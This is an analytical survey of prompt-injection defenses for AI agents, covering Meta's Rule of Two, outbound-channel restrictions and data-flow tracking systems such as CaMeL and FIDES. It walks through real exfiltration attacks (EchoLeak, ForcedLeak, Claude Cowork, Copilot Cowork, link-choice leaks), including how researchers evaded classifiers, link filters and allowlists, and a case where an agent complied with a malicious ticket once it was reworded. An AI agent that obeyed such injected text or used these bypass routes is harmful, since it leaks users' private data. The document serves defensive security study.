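Meta's diagram shows A, B and C as overlapping circles. It labels the overlap of all three "danger" and originally labeled the overlaps of only two "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected to "safe" for the pair AC because such an agent can do harm even without private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. One participant in the Hacker News discussion welcomed the objection, wrote that the rule omits too much, and warned that a single sentence managers like to hear can derail a company's whole approach to security.

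Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta who co-wrote the post, replied on Hacker News that B covers access to any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B may write and communicate freely, but not with "any systems that matter" to its user's security. His examples were an agent in a tight sandbox and one isolated from production systems.

Ayzenberg also accepted that "safe" was the wrong word, and Meta changed it to "lower risk". He called the rule a minimum bar for preventing the most serious effects of prompt injection, not a sufficient level of security.

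Ayzenberg's reply answers Willison's objection for harm to the agent's user. If B includes every system that matters to the user, an agent with only A and C can damage only systems that don't matter to the user. The agent may still harm other people, for example by sending spam, but Meta treats that as a separate problem.

The reply also shows that the three properties are less independent than the diagram suggests. Nobody can change a sensitive system without having access to it, so permission to delete a customer record gives an agent B and C together. An attack that does damage therefore needs only two things, untrusted content and permission to change something that matters. With W for that permission:

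damage → A and W

Theft still requires private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel. Meta's rule combines this three-part condition with what is really a two-part condition for damage. One participant in the Hacker News discussion similarly suggested that useful agents effectively need one of the properties and that the real choice is between untrustworthy inputs and sensitive systems.

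Combining the conditions also makes the rule stricter than necessary in some cases. For example, an agent might read strangers' emails and private files, but be able to write only to a temporary table that no outsider can see and no other program uses. It meets the literal definitions of A, B and C, but an attacker can't use it to steal data or damage anything important. Meta would probably treat it as an AB agent with a restricted form of C, as it does with the travel assistant.

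Under Ayzenberg's reading, the hard part is deciding which systems matter. Meta's 2026 post shows how large that task is at a company with thousands of services and millions of data stores. Meta's access controls depend on who is acting, what the action is and what it would affect, so an agent may delete a table of made-up test data but not one containing employees' personnel records. Meta uses language models to help rate the importance of the data and the risk of each action, and it is working on repeating these ratings continuously because the systems keep changing.

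A system's importance can also depend on who uses its contents later. If developers regularly copy code from a test server into production, an attacker who controls an AC agent on that server can reach production through the developers. Another participant in the Hacker News discussion proposed tracking data flow, so that anything an agent changes after reading untrusted content also counts as untrusted. The developers' tools would then treat the code on the test server as untrusted. Meta's post does not include this step, and without it an isolated agent can still pass an attack on to a more powerful one.

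### Whether C covers an agent's own memory

The mbgsec commentary asks whether changing state includes changing the agent's internal state. Its author guesses that Meta meant only actions on other systems, but considers the question crucial for agents that keep notes between sessions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) observes that modern coding agents keep memory, settings and schedules that outlast a session and affect what they do later.

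Suppose an AB agent reads a malicious email and saves the attacker's instruction in its notes. It later starts a BC session with a fresh context window and loads the notes. If saving notes does not count as C and loading them does not count as A, both sessions follow the rule, yet the attacker's instruction has reached an agent that can read private data and send it out. Similarly, an AB session can save private data in notes that are later loaded into an AC session, which can send the data to anyone.

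One solution is to count saving to memory as a change of state. This fits the wording of C and would stop both attacks at the source, but an unsupervised AB agent could then never save anything to memory. The other solution is to let the agent save notes, each keeping the labels of the session that produced it. A session that loaded a note would then have A if the note came from a session that read untrusted content, and B if it came from one that read private data. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) takes this general approach, proposing a system that tracks where data came from through memory and across sessions.

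*AgentKernel* (2026) argues that giving everything from a session the label of its least trusted input is secure but impractical, because one untrusted passage from the web makes most of that session's memory unusable. Its system instead labels each remembered item separately, which requires working out which sources the item came from. An attacker can write text that makes those sources hard to identify, so an item may look more trustworthy than it is.

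Ayzenberg's reply concerns which outside systems count as sensitive, so it does not settle the question. Meta defines a new session only by its fresh context window, and an agent can fill that window with old notes in its first step. Until Meta says otherwise, a developer who wants the protection of separate sessions has to stop memory from passing between them or treat it as carrying A and B from the session where it was written.

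## Removing the outbound channel

Most useful agents need private data, and many also need to read text from strangers, but few need to contact unapproved servers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, therefore calls the outbound channel by far the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making a system much less useful. Ordinary software can enforce the restriction, as in the vendors' earlier fixes, without relying on an AI model that an attack might fool.

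Removing the outbound channel limits agents more in some jobs than in others. An agent that summarizes documents loses little without a network connection, but one that researches products online or answers customers' emails loses much of its purpose.

### What has to be closed

Different software sends the data through each outbound channel, so restricting the agent's own tools is only part of the work.

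| Channel | What sends the data | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | A tool the agent calls, or a program it starts | Refuse unlisted addresses, or provide only stored copies of pages |
| Images in an answer | The application that displays the answer | Load no outside images |
| Links in an answer | The user's browser after a click, or a chat system that previews links | Remove links to unlisted sites |
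| Messages | An email or chat service | Restrict the recipients, and load no outside images when someone opens the message |
| Records that outsiders can read | A ticket system, database or code host | Remove write access, as Supabase's read-only setting does |

The restriction also has to apply where the request starts. In a 2025 attack called ShadowLeak, a malicious email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature look for sensitive data in a connected Gmail account and visit a web address that contained the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request came from the research agent on the provider's side, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. Blocking the attacker's site on the employer's network would not have stopped the leak. The flaw was fixed in early August, about two months after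 it was reported.

### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode setting closes most of its outbound channels at once. OpenAI announced it for organizations' plans on 13 February in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), and an update on 4 June extended it to personal accounts.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI has already stored. No live request leaves OpenAI's network. If a malicious page contains an instruction to visit an address that includes the user's salary, the attacker's server never receives the request. But search results may be out of date or missing.

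According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on the user's behalf. ChatGPT can't download files to analyze, and code it writes in its Canvas editor can't use the network. ChatGPT may also stop showing images in ordinary answers, but users can still upload files and generate images. OpenAI says it disabled some features entirely because it could not give strong guarantees about them without relying on the model's behavior.

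Lockdown Mode leaves the other two capabilities in place. ChatGPT keeps its memory of earlier conversations, and it still reads cached pages and uploaded files that an attacker may have written. In Meta's terms, this makes ChatGPT close to an AB agent. Injected text can still distort an answer, but an attacker has far fewer ways to get data out.

Apps, which connect ChatGPT to other services, are the main remaining outbound channel. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks apps from writing data or accessing outside services live when doing so would conflict with its protections. In a workspace that an organization manages, it doesn't automatically disable every app, and an administrator decides which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises administrators to enable only apps they trust, and to let those apps write data only if they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result.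 Write actions can leak data, as in the Supabase attack, where the agent wrote tokens into a support ticket.

OpenAI treats reading from a trusted app as a medium risk. Reading changes nothing in the app, but it can bring private data into the conversation, and the agent might then leak that data through another app. An administrator therefore has to consider the enabled apps together.

Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access, which developers control separately. OpenAI labels that access "Elevated Risk". Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. OpenAI does not guarantee that the setting prevents every leak, and warns of risks from enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of capabilities and new techniques.

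OpenAI also says that most users do not need Lockdown Mode, which it designed for a small group with high security needs, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations. Willison infers from the setting's existence that ChatGPT's defaults do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

Both can be right, because most people are unlikely to attract a determined attacker. However, an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim in advance, since a malicious web page can target every agent that reads it. OpenAI's advice makes more sense as a judgment that most people would give up too much usefulness for the protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* points out that in this mode ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. The outbound channel may be the easiest capability to restrict, but closing nearly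 all of it still makes a product that people use to act on the web much less useful.

### Anthropic's web fetch rule

Anthropic uses a narrower restriction that still lets its model visit live pages. Claude's web fetch tool refuses any address that the model has composed itself. According to a version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* from before July 2026, the tool accepts only addresses that have already appeared in a user's message, in the results of tools that the developer's own software runs, or in the results of an earlier search or fetch.

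The rule works because the attacker does not know the private data in advance. To steal a salary through a web address, the address has to contain the salary, and only the agent can see the salary. A malicious page can contain instructions for Claude to build such an address, but the tool will not visit it because it has not appeared in any of the accepted places.

When Anthropic released the tool for developers in September 2025, Willison considered the ban on composed addresses its most protective feature. But he noted that developers often paste outside text, such as an email, into the message that their software labels as the user's. The tool then accepts any address in that email, including one an attacker wrote. A single fixed address can't contain data the attacker doesn't know, so a visit to it reveals only that the agent followed the link, though the agent's choice between several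 addresses can reveal more.

Anthropic warned that some risk of leaks remained. It suggested that developers who were concerned about this disable the tool, limit the number of fetches or restrict it to known safe domains. (A domain is the name of a site, such as example.com.)

### How a choice of links leaked data

In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that Claude could leak private facts without composing an address. At the time, the tool could also follow links on pages it had fetched, so an attacker's site could supply as many acceptable addresses as it needed. Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Paul's site obtained the user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory of past conversations. The site showed the malicious text only to Claude, so a user who opened the site in a browser would have had trouble spotting the attack.

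The data leaked through Claude's choice of links. If a page asks a question and provides a different link for each possible answer, the site's owner can tell which answer a visitor chose by which link the visitor opens. A single choice among n links can reveal at most log₂ n bits, so the number of links limits the leak, just as having only three preset words limited what could reach the bug-sorting agent.

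dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, a post on a personal blog, calculates how much Paul's attack could send. Each page had 27 links, so each choice carried up to 4.75 bits. At roughly 30 visits, the whole attack could carry about 143 bits, which is enough for a few short facts.

An address that the model composed could carry far more information. Anthropic's tool accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. If each character could take 64 values, one address could hold up to 1,500 bits, about 300 times as much as a choice among 27 links. The rule therefore made leaks much slower without preventing them, so it protects a long contract well but a name or a short password poorly.

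Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links found on fetched pages. An attacker can still write a page that tells Claude to open a link, but putting the link on the page no longer makes the tool accept it. Anthropic told Paul that it had already identified the problem internally, and did not pay him a reward.

The fix makes it harder for Claude to read a document spread over several linked pages. As a compromise, dyb suggests letting the tool follow links only on domains the user has named in the conversation. This would restore some browsing but would not protect a user who unknowingly names a malicious site.

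### Permitted services that forward data

Many products restrict outbound requests to an allowlist of domains. This works only if nothing sent to a listed domain can reach an attacker. EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, used one of Microsoft's own allowlisted services to forward data to the attacker.

Copilot had several defenses. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, and a filter removed outside links from answers. Copilot's web page also had a content security policy, which tells the browser which sites it may load material from. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Ravia's team at Aim Labs got past all of them. The team worded the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient, and the classifier missed it. They had Copilot write its link in a less common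 format that the filter did not recognize.

The last obstacle was the content security policy, which allowed images from more than two dozen domains, including every address under Microsoft Teams. One Teams service would fetch any web address it was given. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data. Microsoft's server made this second request itself, so the browser's policy did not apply. Willison describes this as a redirect, but Ravia explains that the browser would not have followed one.

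Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot began stripping outside content of embedded images and of links in the format the filter had missed. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations, which restricts untrusted content as well as the outbound channel.

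Reddy and Gujral also judge that a strict content security policy would prevent the automatic leak in an attack like EchoLeak, but that labeling untrusted text or monitoring outgoing traffic for personal data would not. They based this on published accounts and did not reproduce the attack. Copilot already had a content security policy, so their conclusion holds only if no service the policy allows will forward a request.

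### Permitted domains that change hands

A domain that is safe when a company adds it to an allowlist can become dangerous later. This happened to Salesforce, whose Agentforce platform runs agents that work with customer records. Its content security policy still listed a domain whose registration had expired. The Hacker News (2025) reported that anyone could buy the domain for as little as $5.

Researchers at Noma Security bought a domain on the browser's list of allowed image sources and used it to demonstrate an attack they named ForcedLeak. They put instructions in a form that companies use to collect sales inquiries from the public. When an employee asked the agent about the inquiry, the agent looked up customer data and added it to the address of an image on the researchers' domain. Because the domain was on the list, the browser loaded the image and sent the data to the researchers.

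Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025. Salesforce regained control of the domain and, as Willison (2025) notes, corrected its content security policy. It then added a "Trusted URLs" list to stop its agents from producing links to other sites. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates this change to 8 September.

Regaining the domain removed the immediate danger, and the second list adds a check on what the agent writes. But if another trusted domain expires and remains on both lists, the same attack could work again, so someone has to keep checking who owns each domain.

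The software that compares an address with the list can also have bugs. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which checked only whether an address began with the name of a trusted site. An attacker could pass the check by registering a longer name with the same beginning. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.111.

### Permitted services that accept an attacker's account

An attacker may be able to collect data through a trusted company's domain as an ordinary customer, even if the company runs the domain correctly. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that blocks requests to most domains. One exception was Anthropic's own API, which lets customers upload files to their accounts and uses a secret key to identify each account.

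In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use this. The security company hid instructions in a document, along with the key to an attacker's account. When a user asked Cowork to analyze some real estate files using that document, Cowork uploaded one of the files to the attacker's account. It contained financial figures and partial social security numbers. The user did not have to approve any step.

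The allowlist controlled which service Cowork could contact, but not which customer's account it could use. Johann Rehberger had reported this flaw in Claude's chat application before Cowork existed. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. An upload with someone else's key would then fail, but Claude could still use the service.

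PromptArmor writes that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's report but had not fixed the flaw. After the Cowork demonstration, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was updating the virtual machine to restrict file access. Unlike Rehberger's proposal to limit where data can go, this change limits what an attacker can steal.

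The same risk applies to any allowlisted service where strangers can open accounts, such as file storage or code hosting. For example, Willison notes that the default allowlist in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a site built to let people create an address and view every request sent to it.

### Private messages that load outside images

An agent that can message only its own user seems to have no outbound channel. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which works across a user's email, files and chats, normally asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams, but it made an exception for messages to the user.

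PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed in May 2026 that these messages could leak files. Malicious instructions made the agent send its user a Teams message containing images hosted on the attacker's server. The image addresses contained download links to the user's files, so when the user opened the message and Teams requested the images, the attacker received the links. The links worked for anyone, so the attacker could download the files.

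The attack succeeded in all five trials. It also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models that Copilot Cowork could choose automatically. Five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but enough to show that the attack's success was not a rare accident.

PromptArmor does not report a fix from Microsoft. It suggests that administrators reduce the agent's access to files and block downloads from sensitive sites, so that the agent can't obtain the links. Users can then open the affected files only in a browser and can't print them. This workaround also leaves the channel open, because the agent could presumably still copy a sentence from an email into the address of an image. To close the channel, Microsoft would have to stop Teams and Outlook from loading outside images in messages that the agent sends.

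PromptArmor found another gap in the same product, in the sandbox that was supposed to block network access. Code in the sandbox could not contact an outside server itself, but it could give a web address to a file-copying service that ran outside the sandbox. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes how malicious code used this service to receive commands from an attacker and return the results. The code kept running after the user pressed the stop button. Microsoft confirmed on 19 August 2026, eight weeks after the report, that it had mitigated the problem.

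### What "no outbound channel" requires

Strictly, an agent has no outbound channel only if nothing an outsider can observe depends on the private data. To test this, a designer can imagine running the same session twice with different private data. If an outsider could tell the two runs apart, the agent has an outbound channel. Paul's site was a working channel by this test, even though Claude sent it no text, because Claude would have opened different links for a user with a different name.

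This standard is very hard to meet. As dyb points out, an outsider might also learn something from the timing, order or number of an agent's requests. Computer scientists call these covert channels because nobody designed them to carry information. Cutting off all contact with outsiders would remove them, but an agent that visits live websites will usually still have some. The designer of such an agent has to consider how much information these channels can carry and how much damage a few leaked characters would do.

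An allowlist blocks unlisted destinations only for requests that pass through it. Copilot's content security policy covered the browser but not the Teams server, and Copilot Cowork's sandbox did not cover the file-copying service. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that web search and web fetch in Claude Cowork bypass its network restrictions. Anthropic's documentation mentions this, but users can easily miss it. Designers therefore need a complete list of channels as well as a list of permitted destinations, so that they can connect each channel to the allowlist.

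New tools make it harder to list every channel. dyb counts six reported leaks from Anthropic's products between October 2025 and July 2026 and says each used a different channel that Anthropic then patched. This count is a little high, because PromptArmor says its Cowork attack used the flaw Rehberger had already reported. But dyb is right that the number of combinations grows faster than the number of tools. Five tools form 10 pairs, and twenty form 190. The Copilot Cowork leak came from combining three ordinary features: messages to oneself, images and download links.

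Starting with all outbound channels closed is easier than searching a finished product for open ones. An agent with read-only tools and no network access, whose answers appear in a program that loads nothing from outside, has few channels to check. Whenever the designer adds a feature, someone has to check it for new channels, including other services that may forward its data. Lockdown Mode takes a similar approach by disabling features that OpenAI can't guarantee are safe, but each app that an administrator enables still needs the same check.

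## Removing untrusted content or private data

An agent that answers customers' emails or researches products online needs an outbound channel, so its designer has to remove untrusted content or private data instead. Both are hard to remove from a workplace, because companies copy strangers' text into their internal systems, and private data is stored in places a designer may not think to check, such as the agent's memory of earlier conversations.

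### Filtering by author

To keep untrusted content out, software has to check where each item came from before the model reads it, as the filter in Meta's internal coding agent does. Willison treats anything an attacker might be able to fill in as untrusted. That includes customer records if a public form adds to them, as one did at Salesforce.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a precise way to apply this test. One of their labels records everyone who could have written a piece of data. If text z combines x and y, then:

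writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

A filter can then admit z only if everyone in writers(z) is trusted. For example, suppose an employee pastes a paragraph from a customer's email into a note. Only the employee's name appears on the note, so a filter that checks only the name would admit it. But the customer is also one of the note's writers and isn't trusted, so the filter should block it.

Email is one of the easier cases, because mail servers can verify a sender's address. But Costa and colleagues treated every email body as untrusted in their tests, to get a clear baseline. Their agent failed a task that asked for a password-reset link, because it could not tell trusted senders from untrusted ones.

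### The Jira and Zendesk case

The attack on the code editor Cursor can begin with an email to a support address. Zendesk, a customer support system, passes the email on to Jira as a ticket. According to Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the attack also relied on Cursor's auto-run mode, in which the agent calls tools without asking. Zenity Labs says this setting is common because approving every call is exhausting.

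The agent refused the first malicious ticket, which asked for secret keys. It complied once the researcher reworded the ticket to avoid the term "secret keys". It could then send a key out in a web request or post it as a comment on the ticket. If the company also copies Jira comments back to Zendesk, the outsider could read the key there.

In a second test, the agent found dummy cloud credentials outside the project folder, even though a setting called External-File Protection was on. The researcher had turned off auto-run as a precaution, so the agent stopped just before sending the credentials.

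Zenity Labs reported the problem on 27 June 2025. Cursor replied three days later, advising users to connect only to servers that access trusted content. Willison (2025) calls this "pretty difficult" in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*.

A single server can return both trusted and untrusted content. A Jira server, for example, delivers tickets from both colleagues and strangers, so a developer can't approve or reject it as a whole. Someone else in the company may also connect Zendesk to Jira after the developer has reviewed the server. Even a company without Zendesk may have the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* (2025) reports that the Cato Networks attack came in through Jira Service Management, Atlassian's own product for support requests.

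Blocking outsiders' tickets would stop the attack, but those tickets often describe the bugs the developer has to fix. An employee could rewrite the tickets, or an ordinary parser could extract a few fixed fields, but the agent would lose some of the detail.

### Removing private data

A designer who can't keep strangers' text out can limit the private data an agent can reach. For a browser agent, this means starting without any logged-in sessions. Websites recognize a logged-in user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request. Without the user's cookies, the agent sees only what any visitor would see. This prevents attacks like Rehberger's, which directed OpenAI's Operator to the user's account settings, but it also prevents the agent from doing anything that requires the user's account.

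A separate account for the agent restores some of this usefulness. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. An attacker could still steal these credentials, but could do only limited damage with them. A test environment works in a similar way, as long as its data is invented, because a test database copied from real customer records is as private as the original.

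An agent often has to use a real system but needs only a small part of it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarizes issues from one engineering project, using a credential that can read many projects. The server accepts a request for any of them. A person with the same credential would open one record at a time, but an agent can read everything the credential allows.

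OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account, allows narrower credentials, but these work only if the service that issues them has the details of the agent's task and every system behind that service enforces the limit. Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda instead put a program between the agent and its tools. The program can narrow a query to one project and delete records or fields from the response before the model reads it. The owner of the data sets the maximum access, and the agent's developer can only reduce it.

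They tested a simplified version in 3,621 trials with four models and simulated business systems. When agents had the rules only in their prompts, in 57.6% of trials protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden change occurred. With the program in place, the figure was 0.2%. The share of requests fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. But the share of trials that were both safe and useful rose by about 22 percentage points, so some of the lost work must have broken the rules.

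Removing a field does not always hide its value. In four trials, the agent reconstructed a protected value that had never entered its context window and included it in its answer. In another trial, the number of records left after filtering revealed information.

Some private data also remains after a designer removes accounts, files and credentials. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, for example, needed only saved memories. A designer can turn memory off, but the agent still needs the user's request. If that request is private, the designer can only restrict where the agent sends it.

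### Splitting one task between two models

Some tasks seem to need all three of Meta's properties. To pay an invoice, for example, an agent has to read an outsider's email, use the company's bank account and send money. Several designs handle such tasks by dividing the properties among different parts of the system.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. To summarize an email, the system works as follows:

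1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of that variable. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as a second variable.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show the second variable to the user.

Instructions hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but they never reach the privileged model, which has the tools. Willison allowed one exception. The privileged model may see an answer chosen from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is in the set.

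Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model defeats it. It also fails if a user pastes an attacker's text into the request.

### Paying an invoice with CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind found another flaw in the dual-model pattern. Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay the invoice that the company's printer emailed today, and an attacker has sent a fake invoice with a different account number. The privileged model plans to fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the account number and amount, and make the payment. The attacker can't add a step to this plan, but the quarantined model extracts the account number from the fake invoice, so the money goes to the attacker.

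DeepMind's CaMeL system (2025) fixes this by tracking where each value came from. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values were used to produce which others. For the invoice, it would work like this:

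1. The program fetches the email, and the interpreter marks it as untrusted.
2. The quarantined model extracts the account number. The interpreter marks the number as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
3. The program tries to make the payment. The company's policy accepts only recipients named by the user or on its list of suppliers, so the interpreter refuses the payment or asks the user to approve it.

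The interpreter doesn't have to recognize the invoice as fake, because it would refuse to pay even a genuine invoice if the account number came from the email. To pay genuine invoices automatically, the plan should take the account number from the supplier list and only the amount from the email. An attacker could still inflate the amount, so the policy also needs a limit or a check against the original order.

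### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a similar system called FIDES. It gives each value an integrity label, which is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. If z combines x and y, then z is trusted only if both x and y are, and:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, if Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. FIDES can then block any email that would send the summary to anyone else.

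For the invoice, a strict policy would allow a payment only if both the decision to pay and the account number are labeled T. An account number from the supplier list is labeled T and passes, but one from the email is labeled U, so FIDES blocks the payment.

The policy has to check the account number as well as the decision to pay. Costa and colleagues, in their tests, allowed a payment whenever that decision was trusted, regardless of the labels on the payment details. This prevents an email from ordering a payment, but if the user has already asked for the invoice to be paid, an attacker's account number could pass through as a variable. The paper also defines a stricter policy that would catch this.

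*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests attacks of this kind, which contain false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% against CaMeL without policies. CaMeL's normal tracking reduced the success rate only to 23.1%. Strict tracking, which also covers untrusted values that affect what the program does next without being passed on, reduced it to zero. According to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real systems. Llama Prompt Guard 2, which looks for injected instructions, caught none of the 108 false-data attacks.

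FIDES controls where private data goes, but that data can still leak indirectly. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may learn something about it from those choices, as Paul did through his site.

### When the next step depends on untrusted text

In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. If a user asks an assistant to read an email and do the tasks it lists, the privileged model can't plan the work because it has no access to the email's contents.

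FIDES offers two ways around this. The quarantined model can answer a narrow question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, and the planning model receives only "yes" or "no". Alternatively, the planning model can read the untrusted text directly, but its whole context becomes untrusted and the policies block sensitive actions after that.

*Twin Agent* lets a little more information through. An Explore Agent reads everything but can't take privileged actions. A Safe Agent takes those actions but sees only trusted content and short hints from the Explore Agent. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so each hint only needs to supply what is missing for the next step. *Twin Agent* limited hints to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the test, and had a model check each one for prompt injection.

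This design assumes that an attack on a strong model needs a long text. If each character can take 64 values, a 100-character hint can carry up to 600 bits, compared with one bit for a yes-or-no answer. A 2025 paper on design patterns suggested letting an agent see the names of software functions from untrusted documentation, up to 30 characters each. Willison wondered whether a creative attacker could do damage even with 30-character names.

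The limit also doesn't help much against false data. An international bank account number has at most 34 characters, so an attacker's number would easily fit in a hint. An invoice assistant built this way would still need a separate check on the recipient.

The researchers also tried an attack tailored to Twin Agent on an agent that fixes software bugs. They took over the Explore Agent every time and made it pass on malicious hints. The Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. When they reran those 11 cases five times each, the attack never succeeded, so the earlier successes seem to have been partly chance. But an attacker who can send many bug reports may need only one success, and the researchers offer no formal guarantee. Running two agents also cost about twice as much as running one.

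### Protection and lost task success

Most of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while reading content that may contain attacks. The bug-fixing test used real software bugs, with malicious instructions added to the reports. The table shows results with and without each system. The FIDES figures are averages over AgentDojo's four environments.

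| System | Test and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models with no communication | Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 97.0% → 0% | 61.2% → 0% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0% | 61.9% → 30.9% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 attacks → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| Twin Agent | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.5% → 0.1% | 61.9% → 62.9% |
| Twin Agent | Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 97.0% → 0% | 61.2% → 62.5% |

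The first row is an extreme version of the dual-model pattern. The agent that could edit the code got no information from the bug report, so it fixed no bugs. CaMeL's result is slightly worse than it should be because, to save money, the Twin Agent researchers gave it fewer attempts. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed about 35% of tasks.

FIDES lost much of its task success because many of the banking tasks, like paying an invoice, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and reading the file blocks the payment. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 61% of tasks, because o1 was better at working with variables. The protection FIDES provides depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, but a company wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers will choose.

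Twin Agent appears to give nearly the same protection with no average loss in performance, although its performance on messaging tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. The tests also used standard attacks that did not target its design. CaMeL and FIDES can guarantee that a forbidden action won't happen if the labels and policies are right, whereas Twin Agent relies on the Safe Agent resisting a short attack.

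Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons make systems like FIDES look worse than they are. The undefended agent can take any action without approval, while in practice many products ask a person to approve important actions. They therefore counted the tasks that an agent could finish without any approval. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every important action finished 24% of tasks this way, and FIDES finished 50%. Their improved version, Prudentia, is given the policies in advance so that it can take them into account when planning, and it finished 59%.

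This is the more relevant comparison for Meta's rule, because an agent with all three properties must have supervision anyway. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for an email once, rather than to approve ten actions that follow from it. But if the user overlooks an attack in that email, the agent will then trust the email.

### Whether data-flow tracking makes the Rule of Two redundant

CaMeL and FIDES both track data flow, and critics of Meta's rule have asked what the rule adds to this approach. They have a good technical case, because the rule applies to a whole session, while tracking applies to each value. Under the rule, the invoice assistant has all three properties and needs supervision for the entire task. With tracking, it can pay a listed supplier without supervision, and software stops only the payment to an account number taken from an email.

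Tests of FIDES suggest that this precision lets an agent complete more tasks. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent that gave its whole context window one label, so that reading anything untrusted restricted what it could do afterwards. The Rule of Two treats a session in a similar way. The ordinary agent completed 42% of tasks with GPT-4o and 44% with o1, compared with 50% and 61% for FIDES.

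Willison replied that the rule is valuable as a way to explain the problem, without disputing any of this. His point matters because tracking is difficult to set up. A developer has to control the program that runs the agent, label the data correctly and write a policy for each tool. Costa and colleagues assigned policies to 27 tools for a benchmark with four simulated environments. Willison is nervous about any design that requires users to think about security policies, which he finds hard even after two decades of working on application security. People who connect ready-made tools usually can't add tracking, but they can check whether the agent has all three properties.

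The two approaches can also work together. A strict data-flow policy could serve as the reliable validation that Meta accepts in place of human approval. For example, a company could use the Rule of Two to identify its invoice assistant as risky, then use data-flow tracking to let it pay listed suppliers without supervision.

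## Applying the rules to many tools and several agents

The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two apply to everything an agent can do in a session, not to its tools one at a time. Every tool's results enter the same context window, so an agent's capabilities are the union of its tools' capabilities:

capabilities(agent) = capabilities(tool 1) ∪ capabilities(tool 2) ∪ … ∪ capabilities(tool n)

An agent can have all three capabilities even if each of its tools has only one. A similar problem arises when several agents that each follow the Rule of Two pass text to one another.

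### The MCP census

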